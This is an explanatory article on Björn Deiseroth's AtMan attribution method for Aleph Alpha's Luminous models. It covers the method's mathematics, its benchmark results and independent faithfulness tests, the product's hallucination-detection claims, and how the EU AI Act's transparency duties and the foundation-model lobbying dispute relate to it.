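# Björn Deiseroth, AtMan and explainability in Aleph Alpha's Luminous models and European strategy

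## Who is Björn Deiseroth, and how does AtMan explain a model's output?

Björn Deiseroth is a machine-learning researcher and one of three joint first authors of AtMan, a method for finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", scores each word of a text, or each patch of an image, by its influence on the output. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models understandable to people. The German company Aleph Alpha developed the method with academic partners and published it in January 2023.

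Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. The company sells to businesses and public authorities, and in 2023 its main product was Luminous, a family of language models similar in type to OpenAI's GPT models. In a later blog post, *Breaking Free of Tokenizers*, the company says "transparency and control" had been central to its work since 2019. AtMan gave that claim some technical basis. By April 2023 it was a feature of Luminous, and The Decoder's *German AI startup cracks chatbot black box* presented it as a way to make the models' outputs explainable and verifiable.

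### Deiseroth's role and public record

Deiseroth worked on AtMan as a PhD student at the Technical University of Darmstadt who was also affiliated with Aleph Alpha. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, 2023), a set of slides for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the title "PhD Student" and an Aleph Alpha address. A year later, *T-FREE* (Deiseroth, Brack and colleagues, 2024) still listed both affiliations. By January 2025, when *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) was published, Deiseroth's address was Aleph Alpha Research in Heidelberg and the subject had shifted to how models split up text.

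The AtMan paper went through six versions. An early one, by Deb, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023), *ATMAN*, lists Mayukh Deb first and puts the same asterisk beside Deb, Deiseroth and Weinbach. The last one, by Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), *AtMan*, swaps the first two names. Weinbach had co-founded Aleph Alpha, and his co-author Kristian Kersting, a professor in Darmstadt, was a seed investor, according to PyCon DE's speaker profile, *Kristian Kersting*. The benchmark figures for AtMan therefore come from people with an interest in its success, as is common in industrial research.

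The available sources for Deiseroth's personal views on explainability are mostly papers. The author page *Björn Deiseroth* in the CSAuthors bibliography lists at least 23 of them between 2010 and 2025, and no doctoral thesis. The four oldest, on cryptography, may belong to a namesake. The NeurIPS slides are terse and mainly cover computing requirements. The jointly written paper comes closest to stating a position near its end, where Deb and colleagues call the question of what an explanation is "rather undefined". They add that AtMan shows which input makes the model's output diverge, "even if it would not match the expected outcome".

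### Tokens and attention

A language model processes its input as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in models that accept pictures, patches of an image. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

Inside each layer, attention lets one token draw on others. The model computes a query vector for the token that is drawing and a key vector for each token it might draw on. The attention score for a pair is the product of query and key, scaled by the square root of the vectors' length d:

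H = QKᵀ / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first receives about 91% of the weight and the other two about 4.5% each. Every layer repeats this in several parallel units called heads. In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

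Attention rollout adapts the idea of reading a model's attention weights as an explanation by combining them across layers, but it did badly in tests by Deb and colleagues. Gradient-based methods did better. They run backwards through the network to estimate how much each input affected the output, which requires keeping the intermediate results of the forward run in memory. Perturbation methods avoid the backward run by changing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. But the best-known of them, LIME and SHAP, needed several hundred thousand runs to explain a large language model's output, which made them impractical.

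AtMan is a perturbation method that changes the attention scores rather than the text. It has only one number to vary per token, and the model always processes the complete sentence.

### The calculation

The model first processes the prompt as usual, and AtMan records the cross-entropy of the target, the piece of output that needs explaining. Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the target, so a low value means a high probability. If the target is several tokens long, AtMan averages the cross-entropy over those tokens.

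AtMan then picks one input token, number i, and runs the model again. In every layer and every head, it multiplies the attention scores that other tokens give to token i by the same factor:

H̃ᵢ = (1 − f) · Hᵢ

Deb and colleagues fixed f at 0.9, so the scores shrink to a tenth of their size. The attribution score of token i is the resulting change in cross-entropy L:

attribution(i) = L(target, with token i suppressed) − L(target, unchanged)

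A positive result means that reducing the model's attention to the token made the target harder to predict. AtMan repeats the run for each token in the prompt, and the list of differences is the explanation.

The paper's example is the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the target. The attribution scores in the last column are the paper's cross-entropy values after each suppression minus the starting value of 1.72.

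| Suppressed token | Cross-entropy of "fries" | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.72 | |
| Ben | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| likes | 1.36 | −0.36 |
| to | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| eat | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| burgers | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| and | 0.89 | −0.83 |

Converted to probabilities using natural logarithms, the model's initial chance of producing "fries" was about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" lowered it to less than one in a million. The last row is more surprising, because weakening "and" raised the chance of "fries" to about 41%. An attribution score measures an effect inside one model, which may not match any reason a person would give.

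Suppression also does not remove a token completely. In the example with scores of 4, 1 and 1, multiplying the first by 0.1 reduces it to 0.4, and its weight drops from 91% to about 22%. Even a score of zero would leave the token some weight, since e⁰ is 1. Multiplying a negative score moves it up towards zero, so the suppressed token can gain weight in that head. Deb and colleagues discuss the case of zero in an appendix and tried a variant that adds the logarithm of a factor to the scores, which can push a weight all the way down. The variant did slightly better when they suppressed tokens one at a time and slightly worse in the version they adopted. In a separate sweep over settings, masking tokens completely gave worse explanations than weakening them. The choice of formula therefore rests more on trial results than on a derivation.

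AtMan changes every layer at once. Changing a single layer gave weaker results, though layers in the second half of the network mattered more. The researchers suspected that a token's content survives unless suppression reaches a "critical mass", because each layer also passes its input along unchanged, but they left the question open.

A negative f amplifies a token instead. When a prompt's continuation depended on the words "soccer" and "math", the researchers could steer the model's text towards either subject. On its documentation page *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, Aleph Alpha offered customers this kind of steering as a tool for writing prompts.

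### When the same information appears twice

If the prompt had mentioned burgers twice, weakening either mention alone would leave the other intact, and the model would still predict "fries". Both mentions would then score near zero, even though burgers led to the prediction. This is normal with images, because an object such as a panda covers many patches and the model can still recognize it with one ear hidden.

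AtMan's answer is to suppress similar tokens together. Right after the embedding layer, it compares every pair of tokens by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

s(i, k) = tᵢ · tₖ / (‖tᵢ‖ ‖tₖ‖)

The value lies between −1 and 1. When AtMan tests token i, it also weakens every token whose similarity to i is at least 0.7, using that similarity in place of f. A patch with a similarity of 0.8 therefore has its scores multiplied by 0.2. Without this step, image explanations only occasionally marked the right object and often marked a patch at the edge. The step removed that fault in the images the paper shows.

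The meaning of a patch's score becomes less precise, because the score now reflects what a whole group of similar patches contributed, not just the patch itself. Because the comparison happens before the first attention layer, it should catch a repeated word but will probably miss a pronoun that stands for an earlier name. Deb and colleagues suggested that for pure text a separate model, such as the language model BERT, might find better neighbours.

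### Tests on text and images

The researchers tested AtMan by checking whether its highest scores fell where human annotators had marked the answer. They used two measures, precision and recall, each averaged over all samples and given as a percentage. Precision is the share of all attribution that lands on the marked tokens, so "mean average precision" here differs from its usual meaning in machine learning. Recall is the average score of the marked tokens relative to the highest-scoring token in the input.

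The text experiments used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, each with an answer that a person had located in the paragraph. The model was GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, which was small even for 2023. It received a paragraph and a question, and each explanation method then scored the paragraph's tokens for their influence on the correct answer. AtMan reached a precision of 73.7. The next-best method, a gradient-based one by Hila Chefer and colleagues from 2021, reached 72.7, and two older gradient methods reached 51.7 and 49.5. Chefer's method had higher recall than AtMan, at 96.6 against 93.4.

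Deb and colleagues wrote that AtMan "thoroughly outperforms all previous approaches" on precision, a strong claim for a lead of one point. The gap widens to 81.8 against 77.5 in the interquartile figures, which limit the effect of extreme samples. The test does show that both methods find the answer. The marked passage averaged 3.4 tokens in a paragraph of about 153, so a method that spread its scores evenly would have had a precision of around 2.

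The image test used 27,871 pictures from OpenImages, a public dataset in which annotators have outlined the objects. The model was the six-billion-parameter version of MAGMA, an earlier Aleph Alpha project that adds image input to a language model. It had to complete the phrase "This is a picture of", and the outlined object served as the correct explanation. AtMan's precision was 65.5, against 56.7 for the best rival, a gradient-based method called GradCAM, and 49.9 for Chefer's method. An even spread is a much tougher baseline here, because the objects filled 56% of the image on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would have a precision of about 56. AtMan beat that by about nine points, a real but modest margin, and GradCAM barely beat it. AtMan's recall was only 13.7, which means its high scores covered only small parts of the object.

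AtMan's precision fell to 61.2 on a version of MAGMA with 30 billion parameters, although the larger MAGMA did better on two of three standard tests of answering questions about images. The researchers reasonably concluded that one should not expect explanations to match human judgement more closely as models grow. They could not say whether the cause was a weakness in AtMan or that larger models' reasoning was harder to follow.

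AtMan also outperformed Chefer's method on BLIP, an image-and-text model with a different design from MAGMA, scoring 64.6 on precision against 59.7. In a preliminary run on 10,000 harder questions about images from the GQA dataset, AtMan had higher precision than integrated gradients, an older gradient method (52.4 against 33.3), but lower recall (24.3 against 27.0).

Two problems weaken these comparisons. Deb and colleagues chose f and the similarity threshold on a random sample of OpenImages, the dataset on which they then reported results, but ran the competing methods without tuning them. More seriously, human annotations show where a person would look for the answer, while a model may reach it another way, such as by recalling a fact from its training. An explanation that accurately showed this would score lower. The researchers tried to limit this problem by using what they called "obvious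 facts", where the model and the annotator probably rely on the same evidence. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but critical uses of a language model seldom involve obvious facts.

### Less memory, more computing time

The main argument for AtMan was always ease of deployment rather than accuracy. *Research at Aleph Alpha*, a Heidelberg University talk abstract, introduced it as "deployable interpretability". A company that serves a large model fills the memory of its graphics processors with that model. Gradient-based explanations need nearly double the memory, so the company must either leave much of that memory free or run a second installation just for explanations. AtMan needs only ordinary forward passes, and Deiseroth told the NeurIPS audience that it required no extra memory or machines.

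Measurements show that AtMan needs less memory than Chefer's method. The Decoder's *AtMan could solve the biggest problem of ChatGPT* reports that AtMan explained a model with 17.3 billion parameters and an input of 1,024 tokens using under 40 gigabytes on a single Nvidia A100 processor. Chefer's method needed more than twice as much, exceeding the processor's limit of 80 gigabytes. In Aleph Alpha's public code, *AtMan*, a smaller example with a picture of a panda runs on one RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers, while the version with Chefer's method needs an A100.

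AtMan's drawback is that it has to run the model once for every part of the input that it explains. An input of 1,024 tokens took 1,024 runs, whereas a gradient method makes one backward pass through the network for each target. In the researchers' measurements, running time rose markedly with input length, while memory use stayed almost flat. The runs are independent, so an operator with many processors can shorten the wait by doing them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

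The practical solution was to explain larger pieces of text. In one demonstration, the researchers split an employment contract of around 500 tokens into about 50 chunks at commas, full stops, line breaks and the word "and", then suppressed one chunk at a time, so about 50 runs were enough. When asked which country the contract was based on, the model had to infer the United States from "the state of Michigan", and AtMan highlighted the chunk containing Michigan. The researchers also found such highlights "more human" to read than scores spread over fragments of words.

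## What did the Luminous explanation feature return, and how far could users rely on it?

On 13 April Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that customers could now use AtMan in Luminous. In its press release, the company said the new function would show which passages in a source had caused an answer and which contradicted it, and could withhold answers that had no matching trustworthy source. Under the headline, the company went further and promised "Successful prevention of hallucinations", which are outputs that sound plausible but are made up or wrong.

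Jonas Andrulis promoted the feature by saying that customers often hold verified internal knowledge, and that an AI assistant could now draw on that knowledge alone and always supply the context. According to the release, this would allow generative AI to be used in law, healthcare and banking. The release also linked the feature to the coming EU AI Act. Under a separate sub-heading, The Decoder repeated the claim about withholding answers, though the feature itself gave developers a list of numbers.

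### From prompt to scores

Developers used the feature through the "explain endpoint", an address to which their programs could send requests. According to release notes for Aleph Alpha's Python software, reproduced by PyUp, a program first sends Luminous a prompt to complete. It then sends the same prompt to the endpoint with the completion as the target, and the endpoint returns an attribution score for each part of the prompt. The target can be any text, so developers can also ask about an answer the model did not give.

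Aleph Alpha's reference page, *Explanation*, lists the settings. A developer can score tokens, words, sentences or paragraphs, or split the prompt at a delimiter of their choice. By default, the system picks the size that brings the number of parts closest to 30. This keeps the number of runs low, but in a long document each highlight probably covers a whole sentence. For images, "token" means a 12×12 grid of tiles, "word" a 6×6 grid, "sentence" a 3×3 grid and "paragraph" the whole picture. The control factor is 0.1 by default, which corresponds to the paper's f of 0.9.

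Two optional settings can mislead. One replaces each score with its absolute value or its square, so a passage that made the answer less likely looks the same as one that supported it. The other rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, even if nothing in the prompt mattered much. Both are off by default and are best left off when checking for hallucinations.

The endpoint has no setting that withholds an answer. A user would have had to add a rule that compared the source's score with a cut-off, and the documentation includes no suggested cut-off.

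People without programming skills could see the scores in a web playground, which was free to use according to Scientific American's *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions*. The blogger Nils Durner, who tried Luminous on a photo taken at Milan's cathedral, described an "Explain" function that highlighted parts of the prompt with plus and minus amounts. In August 2023, SiliconANGLE's *Unlocking AI transparency* reported that Aleph Alpha had partnered with Hewlett Packard Enterprise on explainability. Customers who wanted to show the scores in a finished product had to build the display themselves, and none of these accounts describes a bank clerk, a civil servant or a member of the public seeing the scores that way.

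### Adding instead of multiplying

The AtMan paper's main method multiplies attention scores by 0.1. By default, the endpoint adds the logarithm of the control factor to them instead:

H̃ᵢ = Hᵢ + log(0.1)

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a suppressed token always keeps exactly a tenth of its unnormalised weight, which is its weight before softmax divides by the total. Multiplying the score itself doesn't change this weight by a fixed factor. The table shows the third token's share of attention when the other two tokens each have a score of 1.

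| Score of the third token | No change | Score multiplied by 0.1 | log(0.1) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 22% | 50% |
| −4 | 0.3% | 11% | 0.03% |

Multiplication turns a score of −4 into −0.4, which raises the token's share more than thirtyfold instead of suppressing it. Addition lowers the share in both rows, though by less than multiplication does for the high score.

The endpoint offers multiplication as an alternative, but appears to subtract the lowest score first so that no score is negative (the printed formula has a doubled minus sign, presumably a mistake). The problem with negative scores is therefore in the paper's formula and probably never affected customers.

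Deiseroth and colleagues found that the additive form worked "more naturally" for factors that a person sets by hand, but that it distorted the graded factors of the similarity step, which is where it had scored worse. The endpoint's design fits this finding, because it suppresses similar tokens only if the developer sets a similarity threshold. (The sample request sets it to 0. A developer who copied that line would have suppressed every token whose similarity was zero or more.)

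Leaving out the similarity step is reasonable for a short prompt but riskier for documents such as contracts and reports, which often repeat information. *GIM* (2025), a paper on a rival explanation method, describes the mechanism as attention self-repair. When attention to one mention of a fact is reduced, softmax shifts the weight to other positions. If one of those positions holds similar information, the output barely changes. Perturbation and gradient-based methods both then underestimate the fact's influence.

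### What a negative score means

*Explainability*, Aleph Alpha's guide for customers, starts with the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is", which Luminous completed with "cheese". "French" had the highest score, 1.214. If the score uses natural logarithms, as in the paper, suppressing that word cut the probability of "cheese" to somewhat less than a third of its original value.

The second prompt was "I am French and a programmer. My favourite food is", and the completion changed to "pizza". Now "French" scored −1.025, so suppressing it made "pizza" about 2.8 times as likely. "Favourite" scored 0.779, "programmer" 0.349 and "food" 0.278. Aleph Alpha interprets these scores to mean that the last three words together led to "pizza", while "French" made it less likely.

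This describes the numbers correctly but does not explain why the answer changed, since "favourite" and "food" were already in the first prompt, where the answer was "cheese". To find out what "programmer" did, a developer would have to score both foods as targets on the same prompt and compare the scores, which the endpoint allows.

The example also shows what the press release could mean by passages that "contradict" an answer. A negative score marks text that made the answer less probable, whether or not it contradicts the answer. Being French does not contradict liking pizza, and a sentence that does contradict an answer can score zero or above if the model did not account for it.

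The feature works the same way on images. Given a picture of a room and the text "The instrument on the picture is a", Luminous answered "guitar", and the highest scores went to the word "instrument" and the tile with the head of the guitar. This result is sensible, but the case is easy because the picture has one obvious object and the prompt names its category.

### Rome, Italy and April

Aleph Alpha illustrates hallucination detection with one sentence of context, according to which Romulus and Remus founded Rome on April 21, 753 BC. It prompts the model to answer from the context. The model answers "Italy" when asked which country Rome is in, and "April" when asked in which month Rome was founded.

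| Part of the prompt | Score for "Italy" | Score for "April" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use the context | 0.216 | 0.276 |
| Sentence about Rome's founding | −0.181 | 0.85 |
| Question | 3.710 | 2.205 |
| "A:" | 0.110 | 0.776 |

The company concludes that "Italy" is hallucinated, because the context did not contribute to it, and that "April" is not.

In the "April" column, the question scored highest, at more than two and a half times the score of the sentence that contains the answer. The marker "A:", which holds no information about Rome, scored almost as high as that sentence. One should expect this from the method, because without the question the model has nothing to answer, and without "A:" it may not answer at all. A user would therefore be wrong here to treat the top highlight as the source. The useful comparison is between the context sentence's two scores, −0.181 and 0.85.

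Even 0.85 is not much, since it means that the probability of "April" fell by a factor of about 2.3, to just over two fifths of its original value, when the model could hardly attend to the sentence. The remaining tenth of the weight may have been enough for the model to use the date in the sentence. Or the model may have learned the date in training, since April 21 is the traditional birthday of Rome and surely occurs in the training data. The example cannot separate these possibilities. An invented date would have been a better test. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) similarly puts altered answers in the context, and it shows that certain attention maps stay fixed on the altered answer even when the model answers from its training. AtMan has an advantage over reading attention maps here because it measures whether the output changes.

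The larger difficulty is that "Italy" is true. A low score for the context means that the model took the answer from somewhere else, usually its training, and what a model learned in training is often right. An answer can also depend heavily on a source and still be wrong. The model may misread the source, for instance by giving the date of a contract as the first day of work, or the source may state the wrong wage, which the model will repeat with a high score for the passage. *FaithLens* (2025), a work on detecting hallucinations, includes prompts for a different test, in which a language model judges whether a document supports a statement, at least by strong implication, and can return "Contradictory" as a verdict. This kind of check can catch a misreading, whereas an attribution score can't unless a person reads the highlighted passage.

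Still, the idea behind the feature is sound for Aleph Alpha's intended use. The prompt instructed the model to answer from the context, but its answer, "Italy", came from elsewhere. Some researchers call any output that is unfaithful to the supplied source a hallucination, even if it is true. A law firm that asks about its own contracts wants to know when an answer did not come from them. Patrick Schramowski, an AtMan co-author, told Scientific American what to do if the input had little influence on the output: "You should then check the results thoroughly". The magazine also reported that AtMan cannot expose every hallucination or show how Luminous acquired the information that people eat burgers with fries.

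The paper's claim is similarly modest. In its employment-contract demonstration, Deiseroth and colleagues also asked how many wheels a bike has, with "Two" as the target. They report that AtMan was "not fooled" by a question the text did not answer, but they do not call "Two" a hallucination.

Neither the press release nor the guide gives an error rate for the warnings, so users could not know how far to rely on them. False warnings are likely when a document states a fact twice, because the model can still use one mention when AtMan suppresses the other. Developers could reduce them by setting a custom delimiter so that AtMan suppresses the whole source at once, but they would then learn only whether the source mattered, not which passage did. Aleph Alpha kept the Rome example, and the conclusion it draws from it, in later documentation for its PhariaAI platform.

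### Independent tests

Two research groups outside Aleph Alpha have measured how faithful AtMan's scores are. Both were presenting their own methods, so they had an interest in AtMan performing badly.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) compared AtMan with a method that works backwards through the network, dividing the output's score among the inputs layer by layer. The researchers measured faithfulness by replacing an input's tokens one at a time, first from most to least important and then in reverse. If a method has found the tokens that matter, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The faithfulness score is the area between the two confidence curves, and a random ranking scores about zero. The researchers searched for good AtMan settings on part of the data, so they gave it a fair chance.

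In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted AtMan's public code to Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and used it to explain the model's answers to 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0. They masked up to 20% of the context tokens and compared how much the answer's wording changed when these were the most important tokens and when they were the least important. They also measured how well each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer above the rest.

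| Test | Model | Random | AtMan | AttnLRP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, classifying film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b | −0.01 | −0.20 | 2.50 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Faithfulness, next word in Wikipedia | LLaMa 2-7b | −0.07 | 3.31 | 10.93 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Faithfulness, classifying images | ViT-B-16 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 6.19 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Top-scoring token lies in the answer | Mixtral 8x7b | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.96 | Achtibat and colleagues |
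| Overlap with the marked answer | Mixtral 8x7b | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.72 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Faithfulness, answering questions | Llama 3.1-8B | −0.006 | 0.055 | 0.323 | Lan and colleagues |
| Ranking of the answer's tokens | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.113 | 0.315 | 0.565 | Lan and colleagues |

In tests on Mixtral, AtMan was good at finding the answers that human annotators had marked, and it beat every other method in the comparison on overlap with those answers. This agrees with Aleph Alpha's own SQuAD results and with the use the company was selling. But AtMan did much worse when the researchers tested whether it identified what drove the model's output. On film reviews, its ranking was slightly worse than a random one.

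The question-answering result from Lan and colleagues is more damaging for Aleph Alpha because it concerns the feature's main use. AtMan scored no better than attention rollout (0.055 against 0.082), the method that had failed in the AtMan paper. The test might have been expected to suit AtMan, since it removed tokens by blocking attention to them, which closely resembles what AtMan does. One possible reason for the result is that AtMan weakens one token at a time and so misses facts that occur twice, while the test removes many tokens at once and can remove both occurrences. The ranking test was less fair to AtMan, because it used each method's best result from any point in the writing of the answer, and AtMan produces only one set of scores for the whole answer.

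The size of these gaps may depend on how the evaluators removed tokens. *ICE* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports differences of up to 44 percentage points depending on the removal method. But the two groups removed tokens in different ways, on different models, and both found AtMan far less faithful than AttnLRP.

Deiseroth told Scientific American that a bank that calculates creditworthiness with an algorithm could check which personal data led to the result and whether the AI used characteristics such as skin colour or gender. Schramowski added that one could turn off the model's focus on such data. But a credit decision is a classification, and AtMan's scores were weakest on classification. An applicant's data can also be redundant. A first name usually reveals gender, so the word "female" could score near zero in a decision that depended on gender, and suppressing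 that word would leave the name in place. One test on film reviews does not rule the idea out, but a bank would need much better evidence before it relied on scores that showed no use of such characteristics.

Outside measurements support Aleph Alpha's account of how much computing AtMan needs. In tests on summarising news articles of up to 3,936 tokens, Lan and colleagues found that AtMan raised peak memory from 16.1 to 16.3 gigabytes, while AttnLRP needed 24.1. Speed fell from 7.46 tokens per second to 1.66 with AtMan and 3.49 with AttnLRP. AtMan's real slowdown was larger, because its average leaves out the inputs that took too long to finish. Lan and colleagues tested an adapted version of the research code, and the product would have been faster because its endpoint had a limit of about 30 parts. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a backward method can also save memory by recomputing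 intermediate results instead of storing them, which requires one more forward run. This weakens the argument that only a perturbation method can run alongside a large model.

Neither group tested Luminous. Dingemanse (2025) of the European Open Source AI Index, which had considered listing Luminous, found plenty of documentation but not the model itself. An outsider with API access could still have run a basic check, because Aleph Alpha let users set attention controls in any prompt. They could have requested the scores, suppressed the highest-ranked parts of the prompt, and seen whether the answer changed more than when they suppressed random parts.

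## Did European law require the explanations that Aleph Alpha was selling?

European law mostly did not require the explanations that Aleph Alpha was selling. The EU AI Act gives some of the company's customers a reason to want explanations of a model's output, but it does not prescribe AtMan or any other method. Its duties for companies that make language models mainly concern documentation. Nobody could be sure of this in April 2023, because the Act was still a draft.

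### The argument in 2023

In its launch release, Aleph Alpha called traceability a requirement of the coming Act that "has not yet been finalised but is suspected". It also cited a 2022 survey in which about half the companies worried that AI results would be hard to understand. It ended the release by calling its products "the only choice" for businesses and public bodies that wanted to stay independent and keep their data secure.

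The argument linking explainability to independence came from Aleph Alpha and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, rather than from Deiseroth. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, his written evidence for a May 2023 hearing of the German parliament's digital committee, Andrulis argued that customers could hardly use AI responsibly if they could not trace how its important functions reached their results, or could not run them reliably on their own infrastructure. He added that a "European AI" might even be a precondition for a digital public administration that protects citizens' rights.

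The part about infrastructure has little to do with the AI Act, which does not require hosting in Europe and applies to American providers that sell there. A ministry may have good reasons to keep its data on its own machines, such as data protection law or fear of foreign access, but those reasons do not depend on the Act.

### Four kinds of transparency in the final Act

The part about explanations is harder to judge, because "transparency" can mean explaining one output, documenting a model, telling people they are dealing with AI, or explaining a decision to the person it affects. The Act covers these in separate articles and places the duties on different companies.

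When a bank uses a language model to help decide on loans, the Act calls the company that built the lending system its provider and the bank its deployer. A company that supplies the underlying model, as Aleph Alpha did with Luminous, is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks.

| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from | Would AtMan scores help? |
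|---|---|---|---|
| Make a high-risk system's output interpretable (Article 13) | Provider of the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes, as one part |
| Document the model (Article 53) | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | No |
| Tell people about AI and AI-generated content (Article 50) | Provider, and in some cases deployer | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | No |
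| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026, but see below | A little |

The dates include the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities, which are important customers for Aleph Alpha, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

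Article 13 comes closest to what the company predicted. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, deployers must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A provider therefore has to describe an explanation feature if the system has one, but the article does not clearly oblige anyone to build one.

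*Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the article, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of this information, and AtMan would presumably qualify. In the bank's case, highlights on a loan application could help an employee notice that the model had relied on an irrelevant sentence. The instructions must also cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and the arrangements for human oversight, so scores alone would not be enough. Because the instructions must be correct and complete, a provider could hardly omit that AtMan's scores tracked the model's behaviour poorly in outside tests.

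It is still unclear how much explanation will satisfy a regulator. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the Act's harmonised standards had appeared by then, and it deals with quality management.

Article 13 also covers much less than the "law, healthcare, and banking" named in the press release. The National Law Review notes that the high-risk uses include credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk. The list includes a court's use of AI to interpret the law, but not a law firm's search of its own contracts or a bank clerk's use of an assistant to look up internal rules. Yet AtMan was best at the kind of task in these last two examples, finding the relevant passage in a document.

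Article 86 lets a rejected loan applicant, for example, ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A list of scores does not show whether an employee reviewed the model's recommendation or how much weight the bank gave it. AtMan might help the bank find the parts of the application that mattered, but its poor results on classification make it risky to use for explaining a refusal.

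This right formally applied from August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them do not apply until December 2027, so an applicant will probably struggle to use it before then. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has its own disclosure duties, so the bank can't ignore the matter in the meantime.

Article 53 is the one that applies directly to a company like Aleph Alpha. It requires the maker of a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. AtMan is irrelevant here because it scores one answer at a time and does not reveal what the model learned from. Eng Lim Goh of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Aleph Alpha's partner, said in the interview with SiliconANGLE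 that Aleph Alpha had explainability, but that a regulator might also ask, "What data do you feed that model with?"

AtMan is equally irrelevant to Article 50. The European Commission explains that providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must disclose certain texts on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed them.

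### The dispute over foundation models

An earlier draft of the Act had come closer to Aleph Alpha's prediction. In spring 2023 the European Parliament was working on an Article 28b for the makers of foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. One passage would have required appropriate levels of interpretability, performance, safety and cybersecurity throughout a model's life, so the company's guess in April was reasonable.

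But Andrulis quoted this passage to the German parliament as one of several demands that small companies would struggle to meet. He objected to the cost of proving compliance through independent experts, documented analyses and extensive tests, not to interpretable models. Still, he was criticising a clause that might have made his own company's feature a legal requirement. The clause does not appear in Article 53.

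Andrulis was worried because Aleph Alpha had raised 28 million euros by then, which he put at three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI, while large foreign companies could afford many lawyers. He was not surprised that those companies were calling for strong regulation. The draft also left many terms undefined, and the European Court of Justice might take years to clarify them. This uncertainty helped Aleph Alpha sell explanations, but it also made contracts more expensive to negotiate before the law existed, because customers were already raising the expected rules.

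In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) that their joint paper proposed codes of conduct instead, with sanctions only after systematic breaches and an analysis of what had gone wrong. High-risk applications would still have faced binding rules. For example, Meyer (2023) writes in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

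Supporters said they wanted to protect innovation, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments also worried that customers might trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the large ones, which are mostly American. This concern is reasonable and resembles Aleph Alpha's own view that trust helps sales. But the proposed code had no penalties at first, and customers have little reason to trust a promise that nobody enforces.

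Several accounts connect the governments' position to Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral. Tech Policy Press describes a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies, and names these two as fearing excessive regulation. The financial site Eulerpool reported that Andrulis warned at a conference held by the newspaper Handelsblatt that the law could be "existential". In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that both companies had "upped the pressure" on their governments. He describes Mistral's lobbying, including a Brussels office run by a former French minister, but does not say what Aleph Alpha asked for.

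Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argued that the proposal would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the makers of models to the thousands of public agencies and smaller companies that use them. Meyer quoted Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act".

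Neither Vranken nor Verfassungsblog mentions that Aleph Alpha was selling explanations to help customers comply with regulation. It made commercial sense for the company to sell this help while opposing regulation. Under the three governments' plan, a bank with a high-risk application would have faced binding rules and might have wanted to buy explanations, while the supplier of its model would only have had to follow a code of conduct.

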